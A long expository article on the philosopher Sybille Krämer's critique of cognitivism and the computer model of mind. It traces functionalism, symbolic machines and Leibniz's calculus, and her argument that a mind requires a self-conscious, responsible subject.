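# Sybille Krämer's critique of cognitivism and the computer model of mind

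## Krämer and the theory she opposed

Cognitivism is the view that thinking is the processing of information through rule-governed operations on inner representations. Many of its supporters go further and hold that the mind is the same kind of symbol-processing system as a programmed computer, a view known as the computer model of mind or the computational theory of mind. The German philosopher Sybille Krämer has opposed this view since the late 1980s. She argues that computers grew out of the human technique of manipulating written symbols by rule, which people can practise without attending to what the symbols mean. She accepts artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology for carrying out mental work but rejects it as a theory of what a mind is.

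Krämer was born in 1951 and completed her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in Düsseldorf in 1988. She was professor of philosophy at the Free University of Berlin from 1989 to 2018 and then moved to Leuphana University Lüneburg. *Sybille Krämer*, a profile by the Berlin arts centre HKW, lists her fields as the theory of knowledge, seventeenth-century rationalism, the philosophy of language, writing and media, and "symbolic machines", her term for procedures on paper that a person carries out as a machine would.

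Her fullest available statement on AI is an essay of 1992. It appeared in a report of the Association of German Engineers (VDI), *Künstliche Intelligenz*, by Cremers, Haberbeck and colleagues (1993). The editors dated their introduction June 1992, and 1993 is the year of the second edition. Most of her books of the 1990s appear in ZKM's *Sybille Krämer* (2003), a profile from the Karlsruhe centre for art and media, and her own references in the 1992 essay show what she took the earlier writings to have established. In order, the relevant works are:

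- *Symbolische Maschinen* (1988), a history of formalization, to which she refers for the continuity between AI as a technology and the theory of knowledge of the seventeenth century;
- "Denken als Rechenprozedur" (1991), an article to which she refers for the claim that the evolution of symbolic machines is the prehistory of AI;
- *Berechenbare Vernunft* (1991), a book to which she refers for the spread of formal problem-solving through the exact sciences of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries;
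- "Eine weitere kopernikanische Wende?" ("Another Copernican turn?", 1992), the VDI essay, which separates AI as technology from AI as metaphysics;
- *Geist, Gehirn, künstliche Intelligenz* (1994), a volume on contemporary models of thinking;
- *Bewußtsein* (1996), a volume of philosophical contributions on consciousness;
- *Schrift, Medien, Kognition* (1997), a volume on writing, media and cognition that she edited with Peter Koch;
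- her recent writings on language models, among them an essay on chatbots from 2024 and work from 2025 that applies the same distinction to them.

### From behaviourism to the computer

In "Der Geist als Computer" ("The mind as computer"), the essay directly before Krämer's in the VDI report, the philosopher Andreas Kemmerling explained how the computer model arose. He begins with behaviourism, which was influential in psychology and philosophy from the late 1920s into the 1960s. Behaviourists took a mental state to be a disposition to observable behaviour. Someone who wants a glass of beer, for example, will order one in a pub if he has enough money, ask for one at a reception when the host offers him a drink, and go down to the cellar at home if he thinks the only beer is there. For a behaviourist, the wish is just this set of dispositions, and a list of physical stimuli and reactions should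 in the end capture it.

In *Philosophie der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2024) describes behaviourism in psychology as a methodological rule to study what observers can check and leave introspection aside. Some early analytic philosophers went further and claimed that a word such as "pain" means only that a person is ready to behave in a certain way. The same distinction between a method and a claim about what the mind is later applies to functionalism.

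Two difficulties weakened the theory. Nobody could write a finite list of stimuli and reactions for most mental states, and every entry on such a list was open to exceptions. The thirsty man in the pub, for example, may be too thrifty to order. The natural fix is to add "and he has no wishes or beliefs that stand in the way", but this brings back the mental vocabulary that the behaviourist wanted to replace. Kemmerling adds that a virus or a stone also has dispositions to react, so the theory fails to capture what is mental about the mind, though this problem worried committed behaviourists less.

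A stubborn behaviourist could reply that wishes and beliefs, like witches, do not exist. Philosophers call this view eliminativism. But people have explained and predicted one another's behaviour for thousands of years by talking about wishes and beliefs, and the eliminativist cannot say why this works so well if there are no such things. Kemmerling finds no more appeal in the older alternative, dualism, which holds that the mind is immaterial and outside space.

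Functionalism offered a way between the two. It is the view that mental states are defined by what they do in a system, whatever the system is made of. Kemmerling compares this to chess, where the rules define what a king is and a piece of wood, alabaster or lead can play that role. Similarly, the wish for beer is whatever has the typical causes and effects of such a wish, in combination with the person's other wishes and beliefs. In humans a state of the nervous system plays this role, but something else might do so in a creature from another planet with a different chemistry.

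This readily suggests comparing the mind to a computer. A computer can be described as a device of a certain weight and material, or as a system that turns inputs into outputs depending on its internal state. The second description also fits a mind, if perception is the input and behaviour the output. A computer running a word processor can do only a few things, whereas the bare machine can do anything for which someone can write a program. Similarly, a person has a limited set of skills at any given moment but can perhaps learn whatever is learnable. Kemmerling wryly places this last assumption somewhere between a truth by definition and human vanity.

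Kemmerling insists that functionalism does not imply that the mind is a computer. Turning the computer analogy into a theory also requires the assumption that mental processes are operations on symbols. He reports a common argument for this assumption. People react to the information in a stimulus and not merely to its physical properties, so the processes inside them must be sensitive to meaning. These processes must also be physical, because they move arms and legs. A programmed computer is the only material system we understand that has both features, since it handles symbols according to their physical form in a way that respects their content. Its conclusion is that anyone who wants a theory of material minds must accept that the mind processes symbols.

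The weak point is the word "only". The argument infers that the model is true because it has no rival, so its force depends on whether one appears. In the 1980s many researchers thought connectionism was such a rival.

### Cognitivism, symbol processing and connectionism

A cognitivist explains the beer drinker's walk to the cellar by an inner representation of where the beer is, a second representation of the goal, and an operation that combines the two into a plan. According to the University of Freiburg, cognitive science makes a similar basic assumption by treating cognitive processes as computations, which lets researchers study biological and artificial systems together.

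Symbol processing is the classical version of this view. Its rule-governed operations work on discrete symbols, and the rules refer only to the symbols' form. Armin Cremers, Elmar Eder and Ralf Hinze use an old example in the VDI report, the syllogism that logicians call Barbara. If every M is an L and every S is an M, then every S is an L. So "every child is a human being" and "every boy is a child" together imply that every boy is a human being. A machine can draw this conclusion without using the meanings of the words, because it only needs to match the letters and copy them into the right places.

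Connectionists model cognition with networks of simple connected units instead of explicit symbols and rules. For example, a small network might be trained to tell a handwritten 7 from a handwritten 1. Each input unit registers how dark one point of the image is and passes on a signal, which each connection strengthens or weakens. During training, a procedure adjusts the connections after every mistake. Eventually ink along the top edge counts strongly in favour of a 7, although no line of the program contains the rule "a seven has a bar at the top".

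Writers disagreed about how deep the difference between connectionism and symbolic AI went. In their introduction, Cremers and colleagues call it a difference of method only, since connectionists also assume that technical means can model mental processes. Rolf Haberbeck, one of the editors, notes elsewhere in the volume that people also saw the study of neural networks as a competitor to symbolic AI. Kemmerling considers the possibility that the best psychological theory could describe the mind as a symbol processor while the best neurobiological theory describes the brain as a connectionist network, because mind and brain differ roughly as a glance differs from an eye. The question matters more now because, as Müller points out, machine learning with neural networks has become the standard method of AI, so a critique that applied only to explicit symbols and rules would not cover most present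 systems.

### Five theses under one slogan

"The mind is a computer" can mean several things, and much of the quarrel over AI comes from switching between these meanings. Kemmerling distinguishes five theses. For each one, the third column of the table adds a question it leaves unanswered.

| Thesis | Content | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Every mind is a functional system of enormous complexity. | Does it work by processing symbols? |
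| Computer | Every mind is a universal symbol-processing machine with an enormously complex program. | Is every such machine a mind? |
| Analogy | Psychologists learn something by regarding the human mind as such a machine. | Is the human mind one? |
| Simulation | A theory of cognitive processes can be precise enough to take the form of a computer program. | Does a computer that runs the program think? |
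| Strong AI | Every universal machine with an enormously complex program is a mind. | Do human minds work in this way? |

The computer thesis is the claim that every mind is a symbol-processing machine. Strong AI is the converse claim, that every symbol-processing machine is a mind. The two are easy to confuse because they are converses, but the computer thesis could be true even if strong AI is false.

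Kemmerling's wording of strong AI is also too broad. Taken literally, it would count any computer with a sufficiently complicated program as a mind, including one that forecasts the weather. Müller records that the American philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term, wrote of the "appropriately programmed" computer. Strong AI is therefore better defined as the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and does not merely simulate one. Kemmerling comes close to this earlier in his essay, where he asks whether a device with the same functional organization as a human mind would really have a mind. To accept strong AI is to answer yes without qualification. Kemmerling regards the answer as a matter of faith or metaphysical taste and thinks the thesis is more useful for advertising research programmes than for empirical science.

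One of his examples shows how someone can accept the simulation thesis and still reject strong AI. A person drinks from a glass with closed eyes and correctly says, "That is lime juice." A psychologist can ask which factors led to the answer and in what order the steps occurred, and then write the steps down as a program. If the program names the same drinks as people do and confuses lime with lemon as often as they do, the psychologist has a good simulation of how people identify a taste, but no reason to add that the computer tasted anything. A defender of strong AI can answer that "mind" here covers only the higher cognitive capacities, such as inference and problem solving, and not the experience of flavour. The example therefore does not refute strong AI, but it does show that a successful simulation is not enough to establish it.

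A program can perform well without simulating human thought. The psychologist Karl Wender, writing in the same report, contrasts chess programs with the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Chess programs then played at grandmaster level, but most of their developers had not tried to imitate human players, whereas Newell and Simon wanted to reproduce human thinking. Their program treated a problem as a search for a path from a starting state to a goal. It solved puzzles and simple logical inferences but did not generalize beyond them as hoped. To test such a program, a psychologist has to compare its intermediate steps and their timing with those of people, using records of eye movements or of subjects who think aloud. Wender warns that the result depends on how finely the steps are divided, and that no one knows how fine the division should be.

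Kemmerling also distinguishes methodical from metaphysical functionalism. Methodical functionalism holds that treating mental phenomena as functional is appropriate for psychological research. Metaphysical functionalism holds that mental phenomena are by their nature functional and nothing else. A psychologist who measures how long people take to search their short-term memory, and who models that memory as a store with a search routine, needs only methodical functionalism. She can still believe that remembering a friend's face involves more than any such routine. Even a metaphysical functionalist can reject strong AI, on the ground that a computer, strictly speaking, neither perceives nor acts and so lacks the inputs and outputs most typical of a mind.

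In the 1992 essay, Krämer divides AI into an engineering discipline that automates mental activities and a theoretical discipline that offers models of what mind, thinking and intelligence are. She objects to the second, and her objection applies to the computer thesis, strong AI and metaphysical functionalism. A researcher who holds only the analogy or the simulation thesis, or who uses functionalism purely as a method, claims much less, and Krämer would need a further argument against them.

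### The German debate around 1990

Krämer wrote while cognitive science was establishing itself as a discipline in Germany. Springer published the quarterly *Kognitionswissenschaft* ("Cognitive Science") from September 1990 to February 2002, according to the ULB Düsseldorf library catalogue entry *Kognitionswissenschaft*. It published critics of the computer model from the start. The first issue included Mohnhaupt and Rehkämper's *Gedanken zu einer neuen Theorie der Kognition* (1990), an article about the book in which the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores questioned the foundations of AI. Krämer's 1991 article opened the second volume, according to the dblp bibliography page *Kognitionswissenschaft, Band 2*. In the same issue, Rosemarie Rheinwald asked whether machines can speak a language. A learned society, the Gesellschaft für Kognitionswissenschaft, followed in January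 1994. Gerhard Strube and Ipke Wachsmuth, who both served on its board in the 1990s, had been members of the VDI's committee on artificial intelligence.

That committee brought the argument to engineers. Cremers, a computer scientist in Bonn, chaired it, and its members included Krämer, Kemmerling, psychologists, computer scientists, a semiconductor engineer and employees of companies such as Daimler-Benz and Schering. The federal research ministry helped pay for the work. The members wanted to know what picture of human beings AI developers take for granted, and whether it agrees with what philosophers and other scholars have said. Jürgen Seetzen, another of the editors, explains in the report why this seemed urgent. Some American researchers had called the brain a "meat machine" or suggested that people might one day be lucky if intelligent machines kept them as pets. He writes that such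 views had considerably influenced how public research money was distributed in the United States and Japan.

In their introduction, Cremers and colleagues name the people who had repeatedly raised the question of the human image in AI. They list Winograd and Flores and the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus for America, and Krämer and the computer scientists Wolfgang Coy and Alfred Lothar Luft for Germany. According to the editors, these writers all ask about the mostly unspoken assumptions of AI developers. Seetzen notes that the American critics appealed expressly to German philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer, whereas Krämer's essay begins with Descartes and Leibniz, who are commonly regarded as forerunners of AI.

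## Operating with symbols without understanding them

Krämer agrees that AI has forerunners in the seventeenth century, but she looks for them in the history of writing. Her 1992 essay in the VDI report of Cremers and colleagues contrasts two uses of written signs. Alphabetic writing is a technology of communication that detaches knowledge from the person who has it, so that a reader far away or centuries later can acquire it. Operative writing is Krämer's term for notations that people use to solve problems as well as to record them, such as decimal numerals and the algebra of letters. A shopkeeper adding up a long column of prices finds the total by writing, rather than working it out in his head and then recording it. Krämer therefore calls operative writing a tool for thinking and a mind-technology (*Geistestechnologie*), an artificial means of carrying out mental work.

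In *Mathematical Notations* (2025), Schlimm calls a notation operative if it has rules for turning its expressions into other expressions. If these rules, and the rules for forming the expressions, refer only to the shape and position of the signs, the system is a calculus (*Kalkül*). Krämer calls a calculus in use a symbolic machine. In *Symbolische Maschinen* (1988), she explains that this machine "exists only on paper" and is not a physical apparatus with a place in space and time (quoted in the media theorist Wolfgang Ernst's lectures, *Vorlesungen zu Schrift und Zahl*). The machine only transforms rows of symbols, and its operator need not consider what they mean.

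Operating with symbols without understanding them would be a mere game if the results were not true of anything. *Mind, Symbolism, Formalism* (Krämer 1996) therefore sets two conditions for using a calculus as an intellectual instrument. The calculus must have a finite stock of characters and rules for forming and transforming strings of them. Someone must also find an interpretation under which the correct formulas correspond to true sentences about some objects. In the 1992 essay, Krämer requires an isomorphic mapping, in which each object has its own sign and rules for the signs represent the relations among the objects.

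The requirement is easy to state for multiplication. Let v(a) be the number that a numeral a stands for, and let a ⊗ b be the numeral that the written procedure produces from a and b. The procedure is sound if v(a ⊗ b) = v(a) × v(b) for all numerals a and b. The left side is the number that the written result stands for, and the right side is the actual product. As long as the two are equal, a person can follow the procedure without thinking about the numbers. Nobody has found such a mapping for the sincerity of apologies, so there is no symbolic machine for judging it.

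### 27 × 14 on paper

The school method for multiplying 27 by 14 produces this layout:

```
     27
   × 14
   ----
    108
    270
   ----
    378
```

It takes four steps:

1. Look up 4 and 7 in the multiplication table, which gives 28. Write the 8 in the right-hand column and carry the 2.
2. Look up 4 and 2, which gives 8. Add the carried 2 to get 10, and write this to the left of the 8. The row now reads 108.
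3. Move to the next sign of 14, the 1. It stands one place further left, so write a 0 in the right-hand column first. The table gives 7 for 1 and 7, and 2 for 1 and 2, so the row reads 270.
4. Add the columns from right to left. 8 and 0 give 8, 0 and 7 give 7, and 1 and 2 give 3. The result is 378.

At each step, the person calculating identifies a sign by its shape or its column. The 1 in 14 stands for ten, but the person only has to move one place to the left and never needs this fact. If ten unfamiliar marks replaced the digits, and the tables were rewritten to match, someone who did not know that the marks were numerals could still produce the right row of marks.

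The problem is XXVII × XIV in Roman numerals, and a patient person can solve it by rule too. To multiply by X, she replaces each sign with the one worth ten times as much, so XXVII becomes CCLXX. For the remaining IV, she writes XXVII four times, collects the signs and exchanges five I's for a V, two V's for an X and so on until she has CVIII. The two results add up to CCCLXXVIII.

Formal calculation is possible with Roman numerals, but without the advantage of columns. A decimal 2 follows the same rules in every column, so one small table works for numbers of any size. A Roman sign has its own fixed value, so a person calculating with Roman numerals needs separate rules for I, X and C, and new signs as the numbers grow. Krämer emphasizes that decimal numerals both represent infinitely many numbers with a finite alphabet and serve as the instrument with which people calculate. On a counting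 board or abacus, people calculate with counters and need numerals only to record the result.

Zero keeps the 1 of 108 in the third column, but Schlimm warns against treating it as the decisive difference without examining what it does in the system. He also points out that people find a familiar notation natural whatever its merits, so some of modern readers' trouble with Roman numerals comes from lack of practice. In Quanta Magazine's *How Writing Changes Mathematical Thought* (2026), the historian David Dunning makes the related point that a notation is a technology in that people have to invent it and learn to use it.

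### What the calculator needs to know

To work out that 27 × 14 is 378, a person needs to know the tables, the order of the steps and where to write the results. To justify the method, she must also know that 14 means 10 + 4, that 27 × (10 + 4) equals 270 + 108, and that carrying the 2 is correct because 28 is two tens and eight units. To show that the method never fails, she must prove that it works for numerals of any length.

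Krämer and Bredekamp (2013), in *Culture, Technology, Cultural Techniques*, describe this as a growing divide between "knowing how" and "knowing that". Nobody has to answer the question "What is a zero?" to calculate correctly. They attribute the spread of arithmetic to this divide. Calculation had been the privilege of clerical and academic circles, but with Indo-Arabic numerals it reached merchants and ordinary schools. Higher mathematics also benefited. In the sixteenth century, François Viète extended calculation from digits to letters, which allowed mathematicians to write general rules of algebra.

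A person multiplying 27 by 14 on paper can apply the rules without understanding the signs, but she needs to know what they mean to choose the calculation and to check whether the answer makes sense. If she forgets to shift the second row, she adds 108 and 27 and gets 135. She can see that this is absurd only if she understands that fourteen 27s must come to more than ten 27s, which is 270. She also needs to know what the signs mean to recognize that 27 × 14 is the right calculation for the number of apples in fourteen crates of 27.

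Krämer calls the older attitude to signs "ontological symbolism". It holds that a symbol stands for something that exists independently of it, and people who work with the symbol take themselves to be working with the thing, so the idea of rules that ignore interpretation cannot arise. Under "operative symbolism", people build the sign system first and can interpret it in different ways afterwards. Krämer regards both as idealized categories. In her account, ontological symbolism was dominant in Greek antiquity, even in mathematics, and operative symbolism gained influence from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century. "Operativer Symbolismus" was the original title of her 1988 habilitation thesis, published in shortened form as *Berechenbare Vernunft* (1991).

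### Descartes and Leibniz on notation

Descartes planned a universal science, the *mathesis universalis*, that would represent measurable things in an artificial language he designed. According to the 1992 essay, this was a language of pictures modelled on geometry, which represented magnitudes by analogy. A line twice as long might stand for a quantity twice as great, so anyone working with the lines would still see the proportion she was reasoning about. Digits don't show such proportions, since an 8 is no larger on the page than a 4. Descartes chose pictures because he wanted attention to stay on what the symbols meant.

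Leibniz thought the advantage of formal operations was that they free the reasoner from attending to meaning. As Krämer reconstructs his reasoning, a finite mind cannot grasp the infinitely many attributes of things, so people must represent them with signs. Everyday language is too vague for this and speech too fleeting, but written characters persist and can be rearranged. A calculus then guides the reasoner like Ariadne's thread. Leibniz called this "blind or symbolic reasoning", and Krämer also cites his remark that people who reason with calculi become "spiritual automata". Such reasoning required a notation of discrete signs, modelled on algebra.

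Leibniz's infinitesimal calculus shows the benefit of operating with symbols without understanding them. To differentiate x³, a student moves the exponent to the front and lowers it by one, which gives d(x³) = 3x² dx. Mathematicians disputed what the infinitely small quantity dx was. Leibniz replied that they could calculate correctly without settling whether such magnitudes exist as an actual or only a potential infinity. He also saw that the same signs yield algebra if they stand for multitudes, geometry if they stand for points, and logic if they stand for terms.

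Leibniz hoped to extend the method to all scientific knowledge. His *calculus ratiocinator* was supposed to derive every true sentence mechanically and decide whether any given sentence was true. Meier-Oeser (1993), in *Die Entlastung von der Mühsamkeit des Denkens*, quotes Leibniz's boast that with such a general algebra people could not go wrong even if they wanted to. Krämer notes that Gödel, Church and Kleene showed in the twentieth century that such a universal calculus is impossible. Calculi for limited domains, such as arithmetic with decimal numerals, remain possible.

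For the 1992 essay, the failure of the universal project matters less than three assumptions in which Krämer sees Leibniz anticipating AI:

- People can test knowledge and gain new knowledge by operating with a system of signs, provided that the knowledge is propositional, meaning that it is true or false and that a third-person description can state it completely.
- Where the system is a calculus, people can replace procedures guided by meaning with purely syntactic ones, which depend only on the form of the signs.
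- Wherever a process of thought can be completely formalized, a real machine can carry it out, so formalization and mechanization cover exactly the same cases.

All three assumptions describe what becomes possible once someone has found a suitable sign system. None implies that such a system exists for all human thinking. Krämer writes that Leibniz anticipated AI's creed that human knowledge processing can be made fully explicit, but that creed depends on the further premise that such a system does exist, which a successful multiplication does not establish.

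Krämer also insists that Leibniz was recommending a method, in which a calculus prescribes how people should reason to gain reliable knowledge, rather than describing what happens in their minds when they think. But Leibniz also wrote that all our reasoning is nothing but the connection and substitution of characters, which sounds like a description of reasoning in general. Meier-Oeser, who quotes this statement, calls the view fundamental to modern cognitive science and AI. Krämer can reply that the characters are written ones, and Meier-Oeser himself says that Leibniz wanted to perfect the mind's functions in an external medium of signs. Even so, the wording suggests that Leibniz did not always separate method from description as clearly as she does. Her stronger evidence is his explicit refusal to explain consciousness mechanically, which is part of her argument against AI as a theory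 of mind.

### The computer as technique and medium

Krämer reverses the order of explanation that the computer model suggests. In a passage from *Symbolische Maschinen* that Ernst quotes in *Vorlesungen zu Schrift und Zahl*, she writes that we developed the "computer in us" before anyone invented the real one. By this she means the acquired skill of operating with signs as a machine would. On her account, Alan Turing was the first to claim that procedures a machine can execute are suitable descriptions of human cognition. She thinks this claim turns a culturally created medium into "the natural equipment of the mind".

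Mental arithmetic tests this claim. Schlimm observes that even people who calculate in their heads mostly manipulate numerals, not numbers. Someone multiplying 27 by 14 may picture the rows and columns from school. This fits Krämer's account, because the inner procedure copies one that the person learned on paper. But it also means that some thinking does consist of operating with symbols internally. A cognitivist can also ask how the person recognizes a 7, remembers the multiplication table and follows the rule, since the public practice depends on these abilities and its history does not explain them. Krämer has shown that the computer's origins give no reason to regard the mind as a computer, but a cognitivist may have other reasons.

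Krämer and Bredekamp conclude that thinking is spread across people, symbols and instruments rather than confined to an invisible interior, and is therefore partly collective. In the multiplication, 108 stays written on the paper while the person calculating works out 270, using tables that other people compiled. On a modest reading, these aids let people think thoughts they could not manage unaided. The example does not establish the stronger claim that intelligence itself is distributed, since one can still say that the person does the thinking with the help of the paper.

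Krämer prefers to call the computer a medium of human knowledge, and rejects both "model" and "tool" as descriptions of its relation to the mind. The word "tool" suggests that a machine does better what people already do. Ellrich (2005), in *Die Computertechnik als Gegenstand philosophischer Reflexion*, criticizes the related theory that technology extends or replaces human organs, and remarks that the wheel is already a problem for it because walking does not resemble rolling. He quotes Krämer's 1997 remark that the computer also does things for which our behaviour and thinking offer no model. A plausible example is numerical simulation, which Krämer and Bredekamp describe as becoming a third form of scientific practice beside laboratory work and theory. Because Krämer says "also", her remark allows that computers may imitate some human thinking. It therefore counts against treating every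 computer as a copy of the mind, but not against every computer model of a mental process.

In her later work Krämer gave more weight to what the person calculating sees. *Mathematizing power, formalization, and the diagrammatical mind* (Krämer 2014) treats formalization as a way of arranging signs in space so that people can operate on things that are neither spatial nor visible. She denies that formalization is pure abstraction and counts Descartes among its pioneers. The mistaken answer of 135 shows that arrangement matters, because its digits were right and only their position was wrong. Krämer's project *Notational Iconicity* studies writing as both image and language, and in *Der Stachel des Digitalen* she finds digital forms in scholarly practices long before the first computers. Visibility matters more to people who calculate than to calculation itself, since an electronic circuit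 needs distinguishable positions for its digits but nobody has to see them.

### Paper does not calculate by itself

Ernst objects that a machine on paper is not yet a machine. In another lecture script, *Mediengeschichte als Medienarchäologie*, he notes that the old combinatorial methods could neither calculate nor store intermediate results on their own. His best example is the carry. A person multiplying 4 by 7 in a written calculation has to remember the 2 and add it to the next column, and the user of an abacus has to move the next bead herself. Wilhelm Schickard wrote to Kepler in 1623 that his calculating machine carried "all by itself". Pascal found that the gears of his time could pass on only a limited number of carries without error, so he had to devise a different mechanism with weights.

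The objection is right about the word "machine", since a calculus on paper does nothing until someone works through it. Krämer allows for this when she describes AI as creating real machines that execute symbolic ones, and her third assumption is only that a machine could carry out the formal procedure. A programmable computer also does more than carry digits automatically. A person calculating on paper keeps the rules in her head and the digits on the page, whereas Turing's universal machine has both on its tape, so the same device can carry out any procedure someone writes down for it.

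This difference matters to the dispute about the mind because the argument for the computer model that Kemmerling reported depends on a physical system that handles symbols by their form without anyone's help. A computer is such a system, but a multiplication on paper is not, because it always involves a person who understands at least the instructions. Krämer's history explains where the computer's rules came from, but it does not show that automatic execution adds nothing relevant to a theory of mind. To show that, she needs an argument about what a mind is.

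## The argument against AI as a theory of mind

Krämer explains what she takes a mind to be in the second half of her 1992 essay in the VDI report. She does not number her premises, but the argument has five of them:

1. Descartes and Leibniz devised techniques of reasoning that work without a mind.
2. They did not take the machine as a model of the mind, because they thought that only a subject can have a mind.
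3. A subject can say "I" and can answer for what it does. Its self-consciousness is not propositional knowledge, and its judgements involve the will.
4. AI as a theory drops self-consciousness and responsibility as conditions, so that "mind" can apply to any species and to machines.
5. Cognitive ability then no longer depends on moral ability, and this price is too high.

Much of this is history. The philosophical argument depends mainly on the claim that a mind must belong to a subject. Krämer takes this claim from the rationalists and does not defend it at length.

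### Technique without mind

For the history of the technique, Krämer refers readers to "Denken als Rechenprozedur" (1991), an article that dblp lists with a subtitle about the genesis of a paradigm of cognitive science. In her view, rationalism and AI share this technique but not the same concept of mind.

A functionalist can accept the history and still defend the computer model. A mind might consist of a great many steps like those of a written multiplication, even if no single step needs a mind, just as a clock tells the time although none of its gears does. Leibniz, who refused to explain consciousness mechanically, offered a reply to this in the *Monadology*. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor inside an enlarged chess computer would also see only switches,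 even though the computer plays chess.

Krämer relies instead on the link between mind and subject. Descartes gave a different reason in the *Discourse on Method*, as the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann points out in his essay collection *Aufsätze* (2012). Descartes explained the heartbeat, digestion, memory and reproduction mechanically, using clocks, organs and hydraulic garden figures as models, but he did not extend this explanation to speech and reason. He thought a machine could never put words together to communicate thoughts. It would also fail at many tasks, because each of its parts suits one kind of action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument". His argument is about what machines can do and does not mention self-consciousness.

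Krämer draws on the *Meditations*, where Descartes asks what he can know for certain. She could reply, though she does not, that the *Discourse* tells us how to recognize a thing without a mind, while the *Meditations* explain what having one involves. This would reconcile the two texts but leave open whether Descartes was right. He also believed that the mind is immaterial, which few philosophers today accept on his authority.

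The contrast between technique and concept explains why Krämer thinks AI both continues and subverts rationalism. AI as engineering continues the rationalists' search for reliable procedures, but as a theory it belongs with Nietzsche, Freud, Heidegger and the French postmodernists, who treated the link between mind and subject as the founding error of modern thought.

Barbara Becker and Christoph Lischka take nearly the opposite view in the next essay of the VDI report. They think AI researchers have kept the Cartesian subject, because they picture a knower who faces an objective world and imposes order on it through representations. The disagreement is partly about the word "subject". A chess program resembles the knower whom Becker and Lischka criticize, because it represents a board and acts on the representation, but it is not a subject in Krämer's sense, because it cannot answer for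 its moves.

### Self-consciousness

Descartes set aside every judgement that could be mistaken, and only "I think" remained, since even doubting is thinking. Krämer reads Descartes as finding this certainty in the act of thinking, in which I become aware of myself. Citing the philosophers Manfred Frank and Sydney Shoemaker, she concludes that self-consciousness is not propositional knowledge, that it is immune to correction, and that it gives the first-person standpoint a privilege no third-person description can reproduce.

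Immunity to correction does not establish this. "I am thinking" cannot be false when someone thinks it, but that makes it true, and being true is one of the marks of a proposition. The point about standpoint is better. Suppose a woman at a raffle has forgotten which ticket she bought and hears that ticket 27 has won. Someone could tell her the winner's height, the colour of her coat and where she is standing, but she won't go to collect the prize until she realizes that she is the winner.

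A functionalist can build something similar into a machine. A delivery robot with a complete map of a building still needs a marker for its own position, and the marker determines whether it turns left or right. Krämer could answer, in keeping with her emphasis on performing the act, that the marker gives the robot a location but no awareness of itself as thinking. But the dispute would then be about conscious experience instead of self-reference, and she would need to show that experience is more than a function, which she does not attempt in the 1992 essay.

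Krämer also infers that not all knowledge can be made explicit, because self-consciousness marks the limit of what propositions can state. This counts against the AI creed that all human knowledge can be made explicit, but not against every mechanical explanation of the mind, because explaining how a mind works does not require writing down everything it knows. A cyclist cannot state how she keeps her balance, yet an engineer can describe the forces involved and build a robot that rides. Similarly, self-consciousness might arise from a process that scientists can describe, even if it cannot be put into propositions.

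Jürgen Seetzen, who edited the part of the VDI report containing Krämer's essay, shares her concern with responsibility and cannot see how AI products could ever attain it. But he concedes that no simple logical proof rules out what he calls the "hard" AI thesis, the claim that AI will produce a full or even improved counterpart of human beings. He reasons that evolution did produce human beings, though slowly and indirectly.

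### Judgement, will and responsibility

Descartes distinguished two powers of the mind. The understanding covers sensation, imagination and pure thought, and the will covers desire and aversion, assertion and doubt. The understanding supplies an idea, and the will turns it into a judgement by accepting or rejecting it. Error arises when the will accepts more than the understanding has clearly grasped. A driver at dusk, for example, has only a blurred impression of the road, judges that nothing is in the way and drives on. He could have slowed down and withheld judgement, so the mistake is his fault.

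Krämer takes this comparison of error with guilt seriously. Descartes' technique reduces truth to correctness, meaning that a scientist should follow the given rules. She argues that correctness means more in his theory of mind, where the true and the good are the theoretical and practical forms of a morally responsible subject's single striving for what is right. She therefore thinks a rule-following procedure can capture his method while missing his concept of mind.

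Descartes' account of judgement also has a weakness unrelated to machines, which is that people rarely choose what to believe. Someone standing in the rain cannot decide to doubt that it is raining, and a child who thinks whales are fish has done nothing wrong. The idea of guilt therefore suits a careless driver's mistake much better than it suits error in general.

Functionalists can also describe assent without mentioning a subject. In *Ist eine Sprache des Geistes möglich?*, Beckermann (1997) explains how this works in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's representational theory of mind. On this theory, a system believes that p exactly when it stands in a certain functional relation to an inner physical structure that means p. One can picture beliefs and desires as structures kept in two separate boxes, whose contents the system processes differently. In these terms, the driver's understanding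 produces a structure that means "the road is clear", and his will puts it in the belief box. If he withholds judgement, he leaves it outside. Programmers can build an email filter that does the same, accepting a message when the evidence is strong and passing doubtful cases to a person.

The filter still cannot answer for its decisions. Other people can ask the driver for his reasons and blame him, and he can accept the blame. The philosopher Peter Hacker, whom Beckermann discusses, holds that a creature follows a convention only if it can recognize a mistake by some standard and correct it for that reason. Hacker uses this to argue against the idea of a language in the brain. The argument is not Krämer's, but she could use it to argue that responsibility is a standing among people and not an inner mechanism.

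Beckermann replies, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that a rule holds in a community when its members seldom deviate from it, punish those who do, and generally accept the punishment. These are all dispositions to behave in certain ways. He asks how the dispositions of many people can make a use of words correct if those of one person cannot. The same question arises for responsibility. A functionalist can therefore treat responsibility as a pattern in a group, though an engineer could not tell whether a program was responsible by inspecting that program alone.

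Infants and animals are a harder case for Krämer. A baby that recognizes its mother's voice has some kind of mind, but nobody holds it responsible, and the same goes for a dog looking for a buried bone. Descartes accepted the consequence for animals and denied that they think. Krämer could reply that the German word *Geist* is narrower than "mind" and refers to the capacity for judgement. That would preserve her premise, but her argument would then no longer apply to computer models of perception or memory.

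### A mind for any species

According to Krämer, AI theorists assume that a thing can have a mind without being a subject. She distinguishes three strands and cites their authors without going into detail. A system that stacks blocks into a tower shows how they differ:

- In orthodox AI, for which she cites John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, one program holds a description of the blocks and searches for a series of moves that leads to the tower.
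- In revisionist AI, for which she cites Marvin Minsky and David Waltz, the work can be shared out. Minsky's simple agents each do one thing, such as finding a block or grasping it, and none of them knows what a tower is.
- In emergent AI, for which she cites David Rumelhart and James McClelland, a network of connected units learns to stack, and no single unit contains the plan.

Krämer sees the idea of the mind as one autonomous agent gradually giving way to that of a decentralized "agency of minds". Emergent AI is connectionism, so her critique covers connectionism from the start. She also names the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off with probabilities that depend on their neighbours, as a model of intelligence open to the same objection as the computer. She objects that these models lack a subject, and explicit rules would not supply one. Her argument therefore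 also applies to today's neural networks.

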